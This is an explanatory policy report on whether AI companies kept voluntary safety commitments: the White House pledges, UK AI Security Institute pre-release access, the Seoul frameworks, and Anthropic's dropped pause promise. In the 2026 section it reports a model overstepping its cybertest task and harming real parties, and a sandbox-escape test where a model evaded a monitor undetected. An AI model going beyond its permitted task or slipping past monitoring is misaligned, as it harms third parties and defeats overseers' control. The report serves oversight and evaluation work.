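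To prove deception, the FTC must generally show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that the claim mattered to their decisions. Some of the commitments are specific enough for this. A company that promised a safety report on its next flagship model and published nothing could face such a claim, particularly if it had repeated the promise on its own website, as OpenAI did. Other commitments are much vaguer. It is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had failed to "commit generally" to advancing privacy.

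The second requirement is an obstacle to enforcing even specific promises. People choosing a chatbot may never have heard of its maker's programme for detecting insider threats, and the FTC would have to argue that they would have cared about it if they had. A first case also usually ends in an order to change behaviour, not a fine.

But the FTC, unlike outside researchers, can demand internal documents, so it could check how a company protects its model weights without making the details public. The agency had opened an investigation into OpenAI that same July, and Bender and the policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke both described the agency to Tech Brew as an effective regulator in the absence of a federal AI law. Neither expected much from the commitments. The legal risk probably gave companies some reason to keep the specific promises but hardly any to keep the vague ones.

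### The first anniversary

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), she found that companies had taken steps on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but there was less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reports.

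Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said that most of them technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's bounty scheme excluded problems with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's exclusion failed to meet the commitment, but he also thought the language was so vague that a scheme with many exclusions "arguably complies". The same vagueness would make it hard for the FTC to prove a violation in court.

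Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, although the July text named it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyberattack skills, which could be a precursor. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. The commitments set no minimum time for testing, so a rushed test did not clearly break them.

Grant Fergusson of the privacy group EPIC complained that outsiders did not know what companies tested for or what they found. Other people Transformer interviewed considered the commitments a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and gave policymakers a prototype to observe. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023) had expressed the same view when the companies first signed.

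### A score for each signatory

Wang and colleagues made the fullest assessment, scoring all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording. Information sharing, for example, became four indicators: sharing with other companies, sharing with the government, belonging to a forum, and belonging to one whose members exchange information about risks. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise.

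The researchers gathered evidence up to 31 December 2024 from sources such as blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and bug-bounty rules, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

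The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Late joiners to the Climate Challenge programme also did less than early ones. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten signatories. This is nearly the same comparison as the one between July and September signatories, because the six members were the July signatories without Inflection, which scored 36.7%.

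The researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That seems likely, because the commitments were designed for companies that build large models. The first group's extra time is a weaker explanation, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. But the scores cannot show how much any company changed after signing, because nobody had scored the companies beforehand. OpenAI's 83.3% might reflect work that the commitments prompted, or work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to answer this question.

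### Cheap promises and costly ones

If companies sign because promises are cheap, they should keep the cheap ones more often. The scores for each commitment allow a rough test.

| Commitment | Likely added cost in 2023 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Low for basic tests, high for every listed danger | 35% |
| Information sharing | Low for joining a forum, high for sharing real findings | 53% |
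| Weight security | Low if existing protection is enough, high if it must stop a foreign state | 17% |
| Bounties | Low | 34% |
| Watermarking | Moderate for makers of images or audio, zero for others | 92% |
| Public reports | Low | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Close to zero | 55% |
| AI for society's challenges | Close to zero | 35% |

The four commitments with low or near-zero costs have an average score of 47%, and the four that could be more expensive average 49%. Half of the 16 signatories do not make audio or images, so they met the watermarking commitment without doing anything. Among the eight that do, the watermarking score was 83.9%, which lowers the more expensive group's average to 47%. Cost therefore does not predict scores at the level of these group averages. The result is similar for the six Frontier Model Forum members, which average 70% on the low-cost commitments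 and 74% on the others.

Wang and colleagues give a headline average of 17% for weight security, but they also give 22.9%. The figures differ because Palantir gets full marks in their detailed table but is listed in the text among the 11 companies that scored zero. Security has the lowest average with either figure.

On information sharing, red-teaming and public reporting, far more companies did the easy part of the commitment than the hard part. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with that institute. Eight companies showed evidence of red-teaming by outsiders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every danger on the list. All 16 described what their models could do, but only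 five published safety evaluations.

That supports the cost explanation, with two reservations. Researchers can more easily find evidence that companies did the easier parts, since a company advertises its model's capabilities to win customers but has no such reason to publicise a worrying test result. Companies also failed to keep, or at least to document, some promises that cost little. None got the point for helping citizens to understand AI, and only Google and Inflection got one for empowering their trust and safety teams. Companies seem to score best on promises that cost little and also help them to sell something.

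Anthropic does not fit the cost explanation well. It got full marks for red-teaming, information sharing, bounties and public reports, but zero for developing AI to address society's challenges, perhaps the easiest commitment. A company that took its priorities from safety specialists might well have this record. But one company is weak evidence, and Anthropic may not have documented its work on social problems.

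### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they would give a zero to a company that protects its weights very well but tells nobody how. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, and some companies may have kept the others without disclosing it. Secrecy can also be part of good security, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker.

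They reply that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without harm. Microsoft and OpenAI, for instance, both described a secure research environment and access controls. This is a fair argument for more openness, but it doesn't show that companies that didn't disclose such measures had poor security. For most signatories, outsiders don't know whether they kept this commitment.

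The objection is much weaker against the low score for bounties, because a reward for reporting flaws works only if people outside the company know about it. Eight of the 16 companies showed no evidence of a bounty that covered AI. The objection is also weaker for the public reports, because a company that leaves a safety evaluation unpublished has not done what it promised.

Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI and Microsoft both got full marks for their bounty schemes. Months before the cut-off, Transformer had reported that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models and that Microsoft's excluded jailbreaks. Either the companies widened their schemes in the second half of 2024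 or the scoring was generous.

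## Access for the UK AI Safety Institute

Britain obtained its first promise of access to frontier models more than five weeks before the White House announced its commitments. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He also promised £100 million for an expert taskforce, the forerunner of the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI). He presented the companies' promise as a finished deal and did not say when officials had first asked for it.

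The wording was ambiguous, because early access would let officials see a model before the public did, but priority access could mean only that they were served first once a product was already on sale. A week after the speech, it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

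### The Bletchley Park statement

On 2 November 2023, 143 days after the first promise, Sunak announced "a landmark agreement" at the Bletchley Park summit between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He said that only the developers had tested them until then. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

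The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), commits the companies to much less. It lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, alongside ten countries and the European Union. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but is not a party to this text. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They agreed that models should be tested before and after release.

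The text sets no minimum number of days for testing and doesn't define which new models it covers. The participants also left open whether testers would receive a version without safeguards, and whether they could fine-tune it. Developers remained responsible for testing their models and reducing the risks, and the text doesn't let governments delay a release. A developer could give testers a model the evening before launch, ignore their findings and still comply with the text.

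The text also favours a developer's home government. Governments acknowledged a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the named companies are American, so on a literal reading the US government had the main responsibility for testing their models. The text preserves other governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but gives them no right to early access.

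### The April 2024 dispute

Nearly six months after the summit, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The AI Safety Newsletter names them as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had let the institute test its models before release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute any time to test it. Its co-founder Jack Clark responded, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

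Besides the risks of leaks and launch delays, another obstacle was that a company accepting separate tests in each country where it sells would repeat much of the same work. The UK and US institutes had just begun to address this, agreeing on 2 April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute.

People disagreed about whether the companies had broken a promise. In *RobertM's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM correctly argued that the Bletchley text contains no commitment by any named company to submit future models to the institute. But Sunak had publicly described an agreement to test before release, and Clark did not deny in his reply that Anthropic had made one. People who replied to RobertM recalled hearing from policy specialists, including some at the institute, that the companies had made such commitments. One suggested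 that a company still negotiating the terms might find it hard to correct a prime minister in public. Most likely, the companies gave an informal assurance that they and the government understood differently.

The count of three in four is also less certain than it looks. Another commenter had heard privately, from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the Politico story was wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. Supposedly, nobody could say more because those models were secret. This is anonymous hearsay, and it does not change the case of Claude 3.

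Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with access. A spokesperson replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves", but did not defend the companies' record.

### From a first Claude test to deeper access

Less than two months after the Politico story, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch in June 2024. The institute completed its tests and passed the results to its US counterpart, MeriTalk reported. The two institutes tested an upgraded version together that autumn.

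The first test may have been limited. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the institute had received only very shallow access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned it and because the company described its methods for getting past refusals as internal. An inference from silence is weak, but the depth of access matters a great deal. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* explains that testers should have somewhat deeper access than users will, because if testers still cannot get a model to do something dangerous, that is better evidence that users won't either.

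By 2025 the institute had much deeper access to at least one developer's systems. OpenAI gave it non-public versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including helpful-only variants, and let it read the reasoning of the monitor that watches for dangerous requests. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its products, policy enforcement and filter training in response. OpenAI therefore got free work from specialists who would have been hard to hire, which offset some of the staff time and delay that testing involves.

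The institute's arrangements with developers differ by company. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". That December it signed a new research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. On 5 May 2026, two and a half years after Microsoft attended the Bletchley Park summit, the UK institute announced a collaboration with the company on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. Microsoft signed a testing agreement with the US institute the same day.

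### The change of name in 2025

The institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. At the Paris AI summit that month, safety came second to innovation and investment, according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. The Guardian quoted a Labour source as saying that the UK government's planned AI bill had also slipped "into the background".

The institute's emphasis changed more than its main tests when it was renamed. Its first published results, in May 2024, already covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. Under the new name, it did more work on crime, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on reporting flaws in safeguards. It also continued to study wider social effects, such as how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters.

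OpenAI gave the institute deep access in 2025, while a British AI law was becoming less likely. Fear of UK legislation can therefore hardly explain why access improved that year, though companies may have worried about rules elsewhere.

### Access in 2026

Two things disrupted testing in 2026: an accident at the institute and an intervention by the White House.

The accident happened in a cybersecurity test that required Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards for general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own account on 4 August and paused its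 riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The accident showed that security was a real obstacle to deep access, because removing a model's safeguards makes it more useful to testers but also more dangerous.

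Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, during this pause, without giving the institute access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this a first for the company, although Claude 3 had also gone without a test. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, did test Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The pause may have made the institute a less useful tester, but it cannot fully explain Anthropic's decision, because OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra that same week. A better clue is that Anthropic announced it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organisations and coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners abroad.

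The American role became explicit later that month, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. An official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", a quote that also appears in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. If so, either American officials reviewed GPT-6 Astra before the British did, or they did not enforce the policy.

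The companies did not object, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), which cites The Telegraph. The block lasted less than three weeks after it became public. By then, the British government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation.

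By December the institute was again publishing results from an unreleased Anthropic model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses its pre-deployment tests to argue that developers and governments are losing some of their ability to see what AI agents are doing. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected.

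One experiment shows why the institute wants to test models with their safeguards off. The institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. One was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model still refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

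The institute also reported results for a model under the code name DERWENT, without naming the developer. Code names partly solve the confidentiality problem, since the institute can warn the public about a trend without exposing a company's plans. But outsiders cannot hold that company to account for the result.

### What the institute can and cannot demand

Access gives the British government an early view of what models can do. The institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It has since tried to get past the internal monitors that leading companies use to watch their own models, which an outsider can do only with the companies' cooperation.

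The institute can test open-weight models without permission, and its results give a rough measure of how much earlier it sees frontier capabilities when closed-model developers cooperate. In July 2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If every closed-model developer stopped cooperating, the institute could still see roughly where the frontier had been several months earlier, but it would lose the chance to have flaws fixed before a model's public release.

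The institute is a directorate of the UK's technology department. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, provide a version without safeguards, allow more time or postpone a launch. Some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time to test models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

### Start-up trouble or reluctance

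The delay in 2023 and 2024 may have been due mainly to the institute's shortage of staff and methods. The Bletchley statement set its first milestone as building an evaluation process in time for models due in 2024, so nobody expected it to test everything at once. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 new researchers, and by May it had a technical team of more than 30. Access improved as the team grew, which is consistent with this explanation.

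The institute had already begun pre-deployment testing by 5 February 2024, before Anthropic released Claude 3 that March. Google DeepMind gave it access in the same period. The new institute might not have had enough staff to test Claude 3 thoroughly, but Anthropic could still have offered it a few days with the model. Access to later models was also uneven, long after the institute was established.

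| Model | Release | Access for the UK institute before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | None | AI Safety Newsletter |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes, depth unclear | MeriTalk |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Yes, including helpful-only versions | Burges Salmon |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes, an early snapshot | AI Security Institute |
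| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | None | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | ITPro |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes, with safeguards off | 凤凰网 |

Google DeepMind's record is uneven too, since it did not give the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in March 2025.

Start-up problems therefore explain part of the first delay but not the later gaps. Reluctance to disrupt release schedules explains more of the pattern, because companies seem to have granted deep access more readily than extra testing time. Sharing a version of a model without safeguards creates a security risk but need not delay a launch, whereas each extra week of testing might. The evidence is thin, since the best example of deep access comes from OpenAI and the best example of a short testing window from Anthropic, but it fits the cost explanation better than the expert one.

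The gap in late September 2026 had a different cause. OpenAI and Anthropic had each worked with the institute for at least a year, and both reportedly held back models because their own government asked them to. An explanation based on national-security demand predicts this preference for the home government, and the Bletchley text allowed for it from the start.

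## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

A few weeks after the dispute over access to unreleased models, Britain and South Korea obtained a broader promise from developers. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks low enough.

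Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, the French developer Mistral, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax of China, and Magic and Nvidia of the US. The UK government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The summit was the deadline for the frameworks.

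The published text does not list its drafters or the date officials first proposed it. The Bletchley Park summit took place 201 days before the commitments were published, so the negotiations probably took less than seven months.

### The three outcomes

The UK government text has eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes.

| Outcome | What companies promised | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|
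| 1. Managing risks (paragraphs I to V) | To assess risks before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how safeguards will keep risks below them, stop if they cannot, and keep improving these methods | Companies consider outside evaluations, and take advice from their home governments on thresholds, only "as appropriate" |
| 2. Accountability (paragraph VI) | To assign the staff, responsibilities and resources needed for outcome 1 | Nobody outside the company has to check |
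| 3. Transparency (paragraphs VII and VIII) | To publish how they carry out the rest, and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part "if at all" | Companies may withhold details that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose release would do disproportionate harm |

The text also repeats the eight White House commitments in shortened form, which added nothing for the nine companies that had already made them. The new requirements were the framework and the thresholds.

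### The promise to stop

Paragraph IV contains the most demanding promise. "In the extreme", a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described these as thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models".

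But each company sets its own thresholds. The law firm Freshfields read the commitments as letting each company decide which risks are intolerable. The company also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

Letting a company choose its own threshold makes the promise much cheaper. Suppose abandoning a model would cost a company $1 billion, and signing is worth $30 million to it. The company thinks it has a 10% chance of having to abandon the model under a strict threshold and a 1% chance under a looser one, so the expected costs are $100 million and $10 million. It would refuse a strict threshold chosen by a government, but it would sign if it could choose the looser one itself.

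The company can also weaken a threshold later. If doing so would cost it $50 million in lost trust, it would rather pay that than abandon a $1 billion model. Even the strict threshold then has an expected cost of only $5 million, or 10% of $50 million. The Seoul text allows this, since companies' approaches "may evolve" if they explain the changes publicly.

The threshold in Meta's framework depends on whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, according to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under that wording, a model could be very dangerous and still fall below the threshold if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and judged that Meta had set its trigger for safeguards too high.

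xAI's thresholds changed between drafts. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose scores on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained those thresholds, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It has other numerical thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI doesn't specify which safeguards follow when a model breaches one.

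Governments also had an innocent reason for letting companies choose their own thresholds, since they had none to offer in May 2024. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed only to develop proposals for shared thresholds.

### The policies behind the text

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. When METR compared the three in August 2024, all of them had capability thresholds, tests for whether a model was approaching those thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards at deployment and conditions for halting. These are the main elements of paragraphs I to IV of the Seoul commitments. Governments had in effect asked the rest of the industry to adopt the kind of written policies that three companies already had.

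Publishing a framework required no additional work from those three companies, and the British press release limited the request to developers that had not "already done so". The commitments did require a little more transparency from them. Paragraph VIII requires developers to tell the public whether governments took part in testing, a duty that is not among the nine elements METR found in the frameworks.

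The other thirteen companies had 265 days to write a framework. By September 2024, only four companies in the world had published one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Writing one was not especially hard, since companies could copy from existing frameworks and ask specialists for help. SaferAI, a non-profit that grades frameworks, contributed to G42's. Applying a framework is much harder, because a company needs people who can test for dangerous capabilities and security good enough to protect the model. But the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models were well behind the leaders had to publish a framework but might never have to use it.

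The origin of the text fits both the cost explanation and the expert explanation. Specialists at METR devised the measure, a developer with a strong interest in safety adopted it, and governments then spread it on terms that most companies could accept. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped for this kind of "race to the top" when it announced its policy.

### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that ten of the first sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled all their commitments by the deadline. It gave six companies an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

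METR counts published frameworks instead, and its results are more favourable. It had found twelve by March 2025 (METR, 2025), and the total was still twelve that December.

| Status in December 2025 | First sixteen signatories | Later four |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | |
| Published after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
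| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The last two rows follow METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which explains that IBM summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the first sixteen companies (63%) and twelve of all twenty (60%) therefore published a framework. Four of the ten companies that the Midas Project faulted must have had a document that METR accepts. xAI, for example, had only a draft until August 2025, six months after the deadline.

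Companies that missed the March count seem to have given up, since none of them published a first framework in the following nine months. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories published one. Nationality is a poor explanation, though, because five of the eight companies without a framework are from elsewhere. Distance from the frontier better explains the absence of Samsung and IBM, but it is less convincing for Mistral, Europe's leading developer.

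A signature is also a poor guide to a company's general record on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three developers. Mistral and xAI had signed the Seoul text, and DeepSeek had not.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's comparison shows which elements companies chose to include.

| Element | Number of the 12 frameworks that include it |
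|---|---|
| Safeguards at deployment | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

All twelve companies described how they would update their frameworks, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Six set conditions for halting both development and deployment, as the Seoul text asked: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six are also the only ones with all nine of METR's elements. So 30% of the twenty signatories had a framework that fully covered the most demanding promise, at least on paper. METR counts an element as present even if the wording is weak.

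Stelling and colleagues, all at SaferAI when they did the work, examined the strength of the wording. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked all 780 for consistency.

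The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. The three companies that had a policy before Seoul averaged 29%, and the nine that wrote one afterwards averaged 16%. Companies that started early also did better under Climate Challenge and the White House commitments.

The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and three of them helped write the earlier paper it comes from. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is another reason for caution about G42's third place. The researchers graded only the documents, so a company with good practices and a vague framework would score poorly.

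A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best provisions would earn 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to a chief risk officer. Banks and airlines have had such arrangements for decades, so companies cannot blame their absence on immature science. That explanation is more plausible for risk analysis, where even the best provisions would earn only 39%.

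Auditors and risk officers cost little compared with training a frontier model, but they can overrule or embarrass the executives who want to launch it. If the cost explanation counted only money, it would predict that companies readily adopt these measures. It fits the record better if it also counts the loss of control over a launch. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use discretionary phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say.

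### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". Google published no model card, the document in which it normally reports on safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as a breach of both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

Google called the release "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, said on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model was ready for full production. But by that date Google had made the model available to all of its free users, according to TIME.

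Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with test results. The document reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google had also declined to tell Fortune whether the UK institute was among them, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

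The British government was not inclined to press the matter. When an MP asked for its assessment of Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether the company had complied (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, called the release "a troubling breach of trust" with governments and the public. It asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and state who tested each model and when.

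Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also acknowledged that UK AISI had received the model only after its release.

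The complaint is weaker on Paragraphs I and VII than on others. Paragraph I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. It calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google did not clearly breach it by releasing the model before the UK institute had seen it. PauseAI itself claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of this paragraph. Paragraph VII requires public transparency but sets no deadline, so publishing the report 34 days after the model's release did not breach it.

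Google did worst on Paragraph VIII. It had promised to explain how governments take part in assessing its models, and for 157 days it didn't, even when journalists asked. The paragraph has no deadline either, but refusing to answer a direct question does not fulfill a promise to explain. Google could have complied in one sentence, but most likely stayed silent because it would have been embarrassing to say that the British government had not tested its best model before hundreds of millions of people could use it.

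Other companies behaved similarly. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", which would exempt it under the Seoul definition. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. xAI had still released no safety report for Grok 4 in late August, although its own framework committed it to sharing test results. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that his group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London.

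On the day the letter came out, Google disclosed the names of its testers and the timing of the British tests, which it had not done in the previous five months. Publicity therefore gave the promise some force, but only because campaigners read the text closely and journalists kept asking questions.

### Anthropic and the pause

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Later versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures.

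Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Most readers paid the exception little attention, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

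Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. Anthropic now keeps one list of safeguards that it will maintain whatever its rivals do and another of recommendations for the whole industry. The policy states of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

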